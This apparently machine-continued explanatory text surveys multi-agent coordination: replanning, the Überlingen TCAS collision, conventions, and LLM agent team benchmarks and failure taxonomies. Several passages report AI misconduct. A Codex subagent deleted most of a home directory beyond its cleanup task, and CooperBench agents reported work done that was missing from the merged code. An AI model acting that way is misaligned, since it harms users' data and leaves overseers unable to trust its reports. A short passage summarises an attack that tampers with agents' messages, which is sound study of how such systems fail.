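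SyncPlan uses a small neural network, the staleness detector, to estimate the probability that the plan needs correcting. The detector's inputs are the objects that the remaining steps refer to, their current state, and how they have changed over the last three frames. If the probability exceeds 0.7, SyncPlan replans.

You and colleagues tested SyncPlan in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup. During some runs they made an agent drop what it was holding, scattered part of a pot's contents or moved an agent. These are the success rates on one kitchen layout:

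| Replanning method | With disturbances | Without disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| When the detector finds the plan stale | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| No detector | 82.3% | 96.0% |
| At fixed intervals (two settings) | 23.5% in both | 17.6% and 29.4% |

The rates with disturbances match 16, 14 and 4 successes in 17 runs, so the detector's advantage is about two runs. A less trained version with smaller margins of error had a similar gap, 88.7% against 81.4%, which makes the benefit more believable. The researchers trained the detector on the same kinds of disturbance they used in the test, so it might miss an unfamiliar change.

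Replanning at fixed intervals did so badly partly because it kept interrupting half-finished work. This result does not hold for every system, though. With a general-purpose model without special training, fixed-interval replanning succeeded in 64.7% and 76.5% of disturbed runs. In Honor of Kings, a five-on-five battle game, it reached 73.0% and 77.1%, slightly better than the 71.4% reached without a detector. The full SyncPlan system reached 86.3%.

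In the same game, DPT-Agent, a rival system, reached 68.7% with the Gemini model and 71.4% with DeepSeek-R1. Most of SyncPlan's lead came from training its planner on the game. With the same models and no training on the game, SyncPlan scored 72.1% and 74.4%, about three points more than DPT-Agent. SyncPlan's advantage in speed is clearer, since it took about eight seconds on the disturbed Overcooked layout above, while the other systems based on language models took between 23 minutes and 6.4 hours.

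SyncPlan's planner can see the whole game and reach every agent at once. The relief team's coordinator can do neither when the radio mast is down, so it would still need leases and rules for what to do when contact is lost.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

Agents can also receive two current, genuine instructions that contradict each other. This happened on 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each plane also carried a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if necessary, issues instructions to climb or descend.

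The German accident investigation agency reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew begins to descend; TCAS commands "climb" | TCAS commands "descend", and the pilot obeys |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order, and the crew accepts it | |
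| 21:35:10 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Either authority's plan would probably have worked on its own. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS commanded, the Boeing would have passed below it.

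The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The aircraft's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. BFU found that international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. It also noted that the crew had not considered that the other aircraft had very likely received the opposite command.

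The controller did not know about either command, because TCAS did not send them to the ground. The Boeing crew reported its descent by radio 23 seconds after the command, but the controller missed the message while another aircraft was calling on a different frequency. The controller was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance work had disabled the visual collision alert and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone Zurich but could not get through.

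### How aircraft agree on opposite manoeuvres

TCAS has to coordinate aircraft within seconds. Each unit regularly queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radios that report altitude. It estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed. At the altitude of the Überlingen collision, it issues a command when about 35 seconds remain. Two aircraft closing at 600 knots are then nearly six nautical miles apart.

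The *TCAS II Pilot's Guide* (1999) describes how TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate over a data link between their transponders. The unit that chooses a direction first sends its choice to the other, which then chooses the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit whose transponder has the higher address number reverses its choice. The units keep repeating their messages during the encounter, so losing one message need not prevent coordination. This exchange never produces common knowledge, but it very probably produces complementary commands, as it did over Überlingen.

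Those commands work only if the pilots follow them. In October 2002, BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to require pilots to obey TCAS even if a controller gives a contrary instruction, unless obeying would be too dangerous. ICAO later made this the rule. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2002), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, similarly advises pilots to follow the command and notify the controller as soon as possible. BFU also recommended sending TCAS commands to controllers automatically, because a radio report can arrive late or not at all.

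Engineers also changed the software. TCAS can reverse a command during an encounter, for example if the other aircraft is not following its own command. But version 7.0 would not do so while the two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude, according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012). EUROCONTROL lists this flaw as a contributing factor in the Überlingen collision and in a near-collision over Yaizu, Japan, 17 months earlier, when one crew had also followed a controller instead of TCAS. Version 7.1 added logic that can reverse the compliant aircraft's command in what the Flight Safety Foundation describes as a "vertical chase", in which the other aircraft moves against its own command and ends up following the compliant one up or down. Version 7.1 and the newer ACAS Xa/Xo are the only collision avoidance systems that European rules currently mandate,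 according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025).

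## Working with unfamiliar or changing partners

Two TCAS units can coordinate without previous contact because every unit follows the same tie-breaking rule. The opposite rule would work just as well if every manufacturer used it. Such a rule is a convention, an arbitrary rule that works only if all parties follow it. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) uses the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 definition of conventions as self-sustaining regularities that settle a coordination problem with several possible solutions.

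Agents that train together also settle on conventions, often without their designers noticing. The team then works well until someone replaces a member.

### Two pairs that cannot swap partners

Suppose a repair agent and a supply agent lose contact and must meet at either the north or south depot. They receive a reward of 1 if they choose the same depot and 0 otherwise. Two agencies each train a pair separately, and one pair learns to go north while the other learns to go south.

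| | Supply agent 1 (north) | Supply agent 2 (south) |
|---|---|---|
| Repair agent 1 (north) | 1 | 0 |
| Repair agent 2 (south) | 0 | 1 |

Each pair scores perfectly in self-play, where agents work with the partners they trained with. In cross-play, where the agencies swap partners, both new pairs score 0. More training in the original pairs would not help, because those pairs already earn the maximum. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building agents that do well in cross-play without practicing together first.

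### One reward and many partial views

Researchers usually describe such tasks as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). In plain words, several agents share one environment and one reward. Each sees only part of the situation and chooses its actions from what it has seen and done so far. Their combined actions determine how the environment changes and what the team earns. The goal is to find a set of decision rules π = (π₁, …, πₙ), one for each agent, with the highest expected total reward:

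J(π) = E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_T]

This assumes that one designer can choose all the rules together. A newcomer breaks the assumption, because somebody else chose its rule.

Learning adds a further problem, called non-stationarity. While an agent's partners are still learning, their behavior changes, and so the agent's environment changes too. Suppose that on Monday the repair agent goes north and the supply agent goes south. Each learns from this and on Tuesday goes where the other went, so they miss each other again. They could repeat this forever, because each responds to where the other was the day before. Some randomness in their choices would break this cycle, but what an agent learns about a changing partner still goes out of date.

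### Training together and learning to signal

Centralised training with decentralised execution, which became popular in the late 2010s, reduces non-stationarity by training the whole team at once. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) describes a central program that has information about every agent during training. One method learns a separate score for each agent's possible actions and adds the scores to predict the team's reward. After training, each agent picks its own highest-scoring action without the central program. However, the program needs access to every team member during training, and the team can still learn a private convention like the ones about the depots.

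Agents that use learned messages, which Foerster and colleagues studied in 2016, can struggle with a new partner because the newcomer does not know the code. The messages also have to work over a poor channel. Pina and colleagues train agents to send messages that help predict what they will observe next. Compressing these messages with some loss of detail lowered the agents' scores, but the agents could still learn the tasks. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes a method that trains agents to tell damaged messages from intact ones.

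Deliberate tampering is more dangerous than accidental loss because an attacker can choose which messages to change. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies an attacker that calculates which of the messages one agent receives have the most influence on that agent's choice, and alters only those. The paper's methods for choosing the victim, messages and timing, and for crafting the changes, made attacks more effective in half of the 30 scenarios tested. The paper assumes that the attacker knows everything about the system, so this is a worst case.

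Agents can avoid a private code by using ordinary language. In *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used messages written by LLM agents to train a program that turns free text into a short list of numbers. Agents that learned by trial and error could then interpret messages with wording they had never seen.

### Avoiding arbitrary choices

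Other-play, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains agents not to rely on arbitrary conventions. During training, it randomly relabels the options that are interchangeable for one of the two partners. If φ is a random relabelling, the agents maximise

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

Suppose the relief agents can also meet at a crossroads, which earns 0.8 because they have to unload in the open. An agent that always goes north now finds its partner there only half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average. The crossroads has no equivalent site to swap with, so meeting there always earns 0.8. Two agencies that both use other-play will therefore send their agents to the crossroads, even if the agencies have never been in contact.

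The agents earn 0.2 less reward than they would with a shared convention, and without the crossroads they could not do better than 0.5. Designers must also know which options are interchangeable, and both agencies must have adopted other-play.

Agencies that adopt the same rule may still program it differently. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters. They built 22 versions of other-play and kept the 11 whose agents played the cooperative game Yokai well with their training partners. Agents from different versions scored 4.85 on average, compared with 4.89 for separately trained agents from the same version. The small gap is encouraging, but the test covers one game, and one team wrote all the versions.

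Off-belief learning (2021) takes a similar approach to signals. An agent interprets a partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it learns only what those actions literally reveal. This prevents secret codes, but it also discards useful conventions that two partners develop while working together. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) encourages agents to attend to the same prominent objects, so unfamiliar partners can coordinate around what is already in the scene.

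### Adapting to the partner

Research on ad hoc teamwork studies how an agent can join an existing team and fit in. Work on "impromptu teams" appeared in 2005, and a 2010 paper by Peter Stone and colleagues set out the field's agenda. The newcomer typically watches its teammates, estimates which known type each one resembles, and picks a response that suits that type. *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes the field's move from preset rules to models learned from long records of past behaviour, which are difficult to collect for complex tasks. Language models may reduce the need for such long records. In *ReCollab* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025), a language model classifies a partner in the cooking game Overcooked from a short record of the partner's behaviour.

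An agent that only adapts can get stuck with a poor convention. If its partner goes to a badly placed depot out of habit, the agent will go there too, even if the partner would have followed it to a better one. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) trained agents to test whether a partner will switch. Some of the training partners knew only one convention, while others could adapt to several but not all. The agents therefore learned to try a better convention first and give way if the partner did not follow.

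With adaptable partners, this method raised rewards by 10% to 50% over earlier methods when some conventions were better than others. With rigid partners, the researchers report a loss of up to 5%, because the agent spent three to six steps probing before it adopted its partner's convention, while most competing methods did so within three. The loss was sometimes larger, as in one version of a manufacturing task, where the agent scored 74 with rigid partners and the best competing method scored 81. In that task, the competing methods had more trouble with adaptable partners, because each agent kept waiting for the other to commit.

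### A cat, a dog and a light bulb

LLM agents usually have no training for a particular partner or task and have to work out what to do from a written description. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested how well they do this in small games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one costs 10. Alice can turn on a light for Bob or leave it off, both for free, or pay 5 to remove the wall. (Either player can also quit for a small reward.)

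"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good conventions, and each earns 10 if both players use it. Removing the wall always allows a total of 5. If p is the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends, signalling earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. Two strangers have no reason to expect p to be above 0.5, so Alice should remove the wall.

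Many of the models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither meaning of the light was inherently better and that removing the wall was safe, but it then turned the light on to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that a light naturally means "dog", and the pair lost 10. Gemini uses its convention consistently, so it does well with a copy of itself, like the pairs of agents with their depots.

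Newer and larger models are not reliably better. The table shows how often three models removed the wall when they played Alice, for each amount of reasoning the researchers allowed.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

The older GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, and the small model Qwen3-14B did so over 95% of the time. When GPT-5.2 was told that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time. But it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so it had no consistent convention to share with the copy that would have made leaving the wall sensible.

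Wording can help agents coordinate, but it can also mislead them. Some agents matched options in alphabetical order, which fails if one developer describes the options in German, where dog (*Hund*) comes before cat (*Katze*).

### A shared principle and its cost

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text of general principles and put it in every agent's instructions. Their handwritten version tells agents to avoid any signalling convention they could swap for an equivalent one. With this text, all 16 pairings of four models scored 5 in every game. Without it, average scores ranged from −1 to 7.

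The same text lowered scores in a ten-round version of the game, where partners have time to develop a convention. Grok 4.1 Fast, playing with a copy of itself, averaged 96 out of 100 without the text, and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With the text, both took the safe option every round and scored 50.

Learning a convention is better than taking the safe option if the pair plays at least three rounds and Alice keeps her code. If Bob guesses in the first round, he is right half the time, so the pair earns 0 on average. Bob learns from the result what the signal means, and the pair can then earn 10 in each remaining round. Over n rounds, this earns 10(n − 1) on average, compared with 5n for the safe option, so the two are equal for two rounds.

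Caution also fails when one agent has to go first. In another game, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. With the text, Grok 4.1 Fast's agents no longer made the bridge collapse, but their failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because each waited for the other. A 2024 video showed a similar problem at a narrow passage, where two Waymo cars each tried to give way.

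### When agents can talk first

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two LLM agents different halves of a maze map and let them discuss the route freely. Nearly all of the 32 models they tested did worse with a copy of themselves than alone.

In one failed attempt, an agent gave positions as (row, column) and its partner read them as (column, row). The start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in both systems, so the partner did not immediately notice the mismatch.

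A good opening message prevents much of this. OpenAI's o3 began by defining its coordinates and the starting position and asking for missing information. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second, where 1 means a solved maze. Scores were still much better when the weaker model replaced o3 after a single message. Bringing o3 in later helped less, probably because it tended to copy the style of the conversation so far.

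Longer tasks remain difficult even when agents can talk throughout. ALEM, a benchmark from June 2026, puts three agents in a survival game where they gather materials, make tools, build and fight. Some jobs require two or three agents to act at the same time, while others require one agent to finish what another started. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, with each team made up of copies of a single model. The average score was about 6% of the maximum reward at all three difficulty levels. The researchers suggest that most models coordinate too unreliably for the harder settings to affect their scores.

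Building together was the hardest part because agents had to collect materials, meet at one site and act in the same step. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 7% of the available reward for building together, and no other model earned more than 2%. Gemini also did best overall, scoring 15% on the hardest level. A team of three of the researchers scored 22% on that level in a small fraction of the allowed steps.

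Without communication, Gemini's coordination score on the hardest level fell from 17.5% to 5.3%. But these teams were made up of copies of the same model, so their low scores show that coordination is hard even without unfamiliar partners. Six mixed teams provide better evidence about unfamiliar partners. All six scored lower on coordination than the same models did in teams of copies, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, though they averaged 1.1 points higher on the rest of the game. Six teams in one game are too few to establish the size of the effect.

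### Links that form as needed

A newcomer also has to find out whom to talk to. If the communication links between agents are fixed, someone must change them whenever an agent joins or leaves. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, propose borrowing from dynamic ad hoc networks, in which devices form links as needed. Each agent in their system, RAPS, publishes a description of its abilities or interests. When an agent writes a message, software compares it with these descriptions and delivers it to the best matches. If a second supply agent joined the relief team at one o'clock and declared an interest in water deliveries, it would start receiving messages about them without anyone changing the links.

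Agents can revise their descriptions as the work develops. They also rate each other using discounted counts of good and bad outcomes, as in the beta reputation system, and stop sending messages to agents with poor ratings. With two honest agents and three hostile ones, RAPS answered 83% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 33% without the ratings. The ratings can work even when most agents are hostile because each agent uses a language model to check the answers it receives. Such checks are easier for exam questions than for reports about pumps.

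The main experiments varied the number of agents between runs, but no agents joined or left during a task, so the evidence for RAPS's central claim is indirect. Matching messages to interests also does not ensure that the receiver understands them. For example, the new supply agent could receive every delivery order and still read the coordinates backwards.

### Agreeing in advance or working it out on the spot

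Agreeing on conventions in advance is enough when designers can foresee the situation and someone can make everybody follow the rule. It is also the only safe choice when the first mistake may be fatal, as with two aircraft on a collision course, which cannot learn each other's habits by trial and error. Davidson and colleagues object that nobody can write a protocol for every situation in which independently built agents might meet, or force all their owners to use it. That is a good argument against relying on protocols alone, but developers can still agree on rules for a few dangerous and predictable cases, such as who gives way on a narrow bridge.

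Partners can work out how to coordinate on the spot if they can talk before acting, or if they will meet often enough to learn from mistakes that do little harm. At least one of them must also be able to adapt. The models' results in the light bulb game suggest that designers should not rely on an LLM agent to recognise when these conditions are missing.

The relief team could combine the two approaches by agreeing in advance on how newcomers introduce themselves. Before the second supply agent gets a truck, it and the coordinator would exchange their map coordinates, units, clock times and current version of the objective, then check them against a known landmark whose row and column numbers differ, so that a swap shows up. Fixed rules would cover urgent cases. For example, the truck with the lower number would cross a single-lane bridge first. The agents could work out the rest as they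 go, but a shared convention does not settle how far to trust the newcomer's reports.

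## Coordination failures in teams of language-model agents

The two agents that misread each other's maze coordinates had the same goal, and nobody was attacking them. Researchers have found many such failures by reading traces, which are full records of what each agent wrote and did during a run.

### Fourteen types of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which several later studies use. The taxonomy is based on 150 traces and sorts 14 types of failure into three groups. Human annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a κ of 0.88 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). A language model then labelled the much larger MAST dataset, which has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT, ChatDev and AG2. The dataset's human-labelled part has only 19 traces.

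| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| System design | Breaking the task's requirements, stepping outside a role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring a teammate, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Checking the result | Stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, accepting a wrong result |

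The user asked the Codex subagent to clean up one project, but it deleted most of a home directory. It broke the task's requirements, which is a system design failure in MAST. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace that illustrates MAST's other two groups of failures. The reviewer on a team building a file-transfer tool asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester ignored this and wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, which is misalignment between agents. The next review accepted those tests, which is a checking failure.

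*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports that teams of language-model agents failed at between 41% and 87% of their tasks, depending on the framework. It describes these failure rates as "in production", but the traces come from benchmarks. It also cites MAST's finding that 79% of the failures came from specification and coordination, not from the limits of the model. The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all far behind current ones, so better models might not make the same mistakes.

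Newer models still have trouble with checking. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports how often agents accepted a wrong result:

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Part of this gap exists by definition, since any check that accepts a wrong final answer is incorrect. The right-hand column shows that agents often make one of MAST's mistakes and still complete the task. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a separate taxonomy based only on failed runs, so it cannot show how often the same mistakes do no harm.

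*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on the limitations of LLM agents and finds that MAST's groups broadly match its categories. This is weak confirmation of MAST, because the review drew its categories partly from MAST and only two of the 27 papers focus mainly on coordination.

### Using a team's topology to diagnose its failures

Liu and colleagues tested whether different topologies tend to fail in different ways. In 851 of the MAST traces, they found a strong statistical association:

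| Topology | Framework | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of stages | ChatDev | Information goes missing between stages |
| Hub | Magentic | Checks miss the workers' errors |
| Shared pool of messages | MetaGPT | Agents reinterpret requirements and contradict each other |

In other traces, where agents worked as equals, they tended to confuse their roles or wait for each other. But each framework in the table has only one topology, so the differences may come from the frameworks. The researchers also built all four topologies in a single framework and report similar patterns, but only qualitatively.

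Their diagnostic tool, MAScope, infers a team's topology from its messages. It then prompts a language model to diagnose the trace, given that topology and how often each failure occurs in it. With the correct topology, a small model's F1 score (averaged over the 14 failure types) rose from 0.173 to 0.350, and a larger model's rose from 0.372 to 0.399.

On traces where the researchers had inserted the faults, the small model improved only from 0.304 to 0.321. The failure rates in the prompt came from an earlier release of the MAST data. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from including information in the prompt about which failures are common in that data. All these scores are low, so MAScope could help an engineer decide where to look first, but it is not reliable enough to trigger automatic repairs.

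### Two coding agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures what teams lose by dividing work. The benchmark has 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents each get a feature to add to the same program. The researchers wrote joint solutions to prove that the features are compatible, but the separate reference solutions conflict in 77% of tasks.

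Each agent works on its own copy of the program and can't see its partner's changes, but the two can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

Across five models, pairs succeeded 30% less often on average than a single agent. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 25% of tasks, about half the single-agent rate. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

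Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, but being able to communicate did not significantly raise their success rate. It did reduce merge conflicts. These occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent stated a plan in its first turn and in 51.5% of other runs. Conflicts were also less common when agents named exact files and lines. Code that merges without conflict can still fail to work together. One pair of agents divided up the lines correctly but failed because they never discussed which parameter values to use.

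### Why the pairs failed

The researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- Wrong beliefs about the partner (42%): two agents told each other exactly what they would add and where, but one then worked as if the other's code would not exist.
- Broken commitments (32%): an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done, but the merged program did not contain it.
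- Poor communication (26%): an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer, so both continued on assumptions that might not match. Other agents sent vague messages, repeated themselves or passed on information too late.

These percentages are rough because they come from a small sample and depend on the readers' judgement. But they suggest that clearer messages alone would leave most of the problem unsolved, because in the largest group the partner had already received the relevant information.

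Khatua and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may contribute to this. Developers train models to distrust claims they cannot verify, but an agent that cannot see its partner's work has to rely on such claims. A simple remedy would be for agents to paste the changed lines into their messages, so that the partner has something to check. In successful runs, agents confirmed who would do what, assigned each other exact line ranges, or offered a choice between fully specified plans.

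In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added a feature, some decline would be expected even with perfect coordination, because every feature has to work. If features succeed independently, the two-agent result implies 57% for three agents and 47% for four, so the actual decline was steeper.

Khatua and colleagues added a human comparison in an October 2026 version of the paper and found that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under constraints where agents solved three in ten. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time, so dividing the work does not fully explain the failures.

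### Newer models and enforced rules

In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) published a new run with GPT-5.5. The agents could now share code through Git, a version-control program that tracks and merges changes.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Two equal agents with Git | 51% |
| One agent | 56% |
| A lead and a member with a shared task list and notes | 61% |

The gap between equal pairs and a single agent is much smaller here and could partly be chance. Both the model and the tools had changed, so the run does not show which helped. The shared records seem to matter for the team with a lead. In a trial on about 50 tasks, that team's success rate fell from 62% to 42% without the task list and to 33% without the shared notes.

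Combining the work was still the main difficulty. In 32% of tasks, the two agents with equal roles copied each other's changes until both submitted the same code, which had lost one of the features. In teams with a lead, 87% of failures were programs too broken for any test to start.

Equal partners can also match a single agent. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents with a single agent on 47 CooperBench tasks, using the same model for both. The single agent solved 26 tasks, and ordinary pairs again solved fewer. Pairs using the Relic system solved 28, so they avoided the loss but did not really improve on working alone.

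Relic turns lessons from past failures into rules that software enforces. For example, if changes to shared interfaces keep breaking a program, an agent can propose requiring a reviewer and up-to-date tests for such changes. Once the team approves the rule, it applies to whoever holds the role, including agents that join later. In a separate experiment on larger programs, new teams got 25.4% of the required behaviour right without inherited rules, 34.6% when they could read the rules, and 41.2% when software also enforced them.

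Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 CooperBench tasks as broken. If no correct solution can pass those tasks, earlier scores on the full benchmark are too low for both single agents and pairs. In that case, the human pairs' success rate of nine in ten could not have come from the full set, because at most 72% of its tasks could be passed.

Another approach, in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), is to prevent conflicts through scheduling before work starts. Each job lists the parts of the program it will change, and the planner runs jobs at the same time only if those parts do not overlap. If one agent changes an interface that another uses, the planner merges the interface change first. Warning an agent after a conflict appears may be too late, because agents work in seconds. But the schedule depends on accurate lists, and an agent may not know in advance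 everything it will need to change.

### When extra agents help

In their scaling study, Kim and colleagues also compared the performance of independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams with that of a single agent. They used six kinds of task, nine models and 260 configurations in total, and kept tools, prompts and total token budgets the same for every structure.

Centralised teams doing financial analysis had the best result, with success rising from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Independent teams planning how to make objects in the game Minecraft had the worst, with success falling from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. The average effect over all tasks and team structures was −0.3%.

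Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study regulation and news, another company filings, and a third the effect on operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. But making an object in Minecraft is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. When a team did the task, one agent handled the recipe, another handled the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third did the necessary work.

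The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the results. In slightly simplified form, its estimate of how extra agents affect success is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, in standard deviations from the average. The effect becomes negative when P exceeds 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. A strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, while the cost of coordination remains.

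The threshold is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below average to 0.66 above. Some results also do not fit the threshold. Decentralised teams still gained 5.6% on office tasks, where the single agent scored 62.9%, and centralised teams lost 19.2% on command-line tasks, where it scored only 34.4%.

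The full model accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so measuring coordination adds little to the prediction. The full model picked the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations, but these came from benchmarks already in the data. It is much less reliable at predicting success rates on a new kind of task.

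### What an error amplification of 17.2 means

The study's best-known figures are for error amplification, which was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These are "trace-level" estimates of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each trace, so they do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The last column of this table, calculated from the average success rates, compares how often each structure failed at its task.

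| Structure | Average success | Trace-level amplification | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

(Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the relative failure rate.)

The amplification value of 17.2 is hard to interpret and is a poor basis for predicting how much damage an error will do. Members of an independent team never communicate, and the same study records no coordination failures for them. The researchers also used one amplification value per team structure for all six benchmarks, and in their statistical model it had no significant effect on success (p = 0.66).

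Teams whose agents check each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. In an independent team, no agent compares the answers, so any member's mistake goes into the result uncorrected.

### A hub that checks and a hub that repeats

A central checker can help a team even though the false notice that Xie and colleagues planted in a manager reached every agent. In that experiment, the error started with the manager, and the workers relied on what it sent them. In the scaling study, the orchestrator compared the workers' answers before combining them, so it could catch a worker's mistake. A hub that forwards everything unchecked would spread that mistake to the whole team.

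Even a hub that checks its workers can make mistakes. CooperBench calls the lead agent a single point of failure because nobody repairs the program after the lead combines the changes. Running the tests on the combined program and returning any failures to the lead would check the result without relying on the lead's judgement.

### Coordination as a separate design layer

When one team structure beats another, the winning agents may have had more information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore argue that designers should specify coordination separately from the agents and the information they have. Their specification covers seven things: which agents exist, who may message whom, who decides, when agents act, how the team combines their answers, when it stops, and what happens if an agent fails. A designer could then change one of these and measure the effect.

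The researchers tested five structures on 100 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Every structure used Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and prompt template, but the amount of computing varied because some structures need more. The researchers predicted how each structure would affect calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For example, they expected making agents talk until they agreed to weaken that ability.

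Three of the five predictions held, but no difference between two structures remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers estimate that detecting a difference of the size they were looking for would take about 350 questions per structure. Separating the layers is a sensible way to make the comparison fair, but this study was too small to show which structure causes which failure.

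### Ten thousand agents on one proof

Kim and colleagues warn that beyond three or four agents, communication leaves each agent too little capacity to reason. This limit applies under a fixed budget, which in their study averaged 4,800 tokens for the whole team. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a team of about 10,000 agents that solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026. They proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time.

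OpenAI has published only an outline of how it coordinated the work:

1. It divided the agents into groups of different sizes, whose members could message each other.
2. It gave separate groups different versions of the problem. Some versions called for a proof that the flow always stays smooth, and others for a proof that it can break down.
3. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches.
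4. After some time, it used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts for the others.
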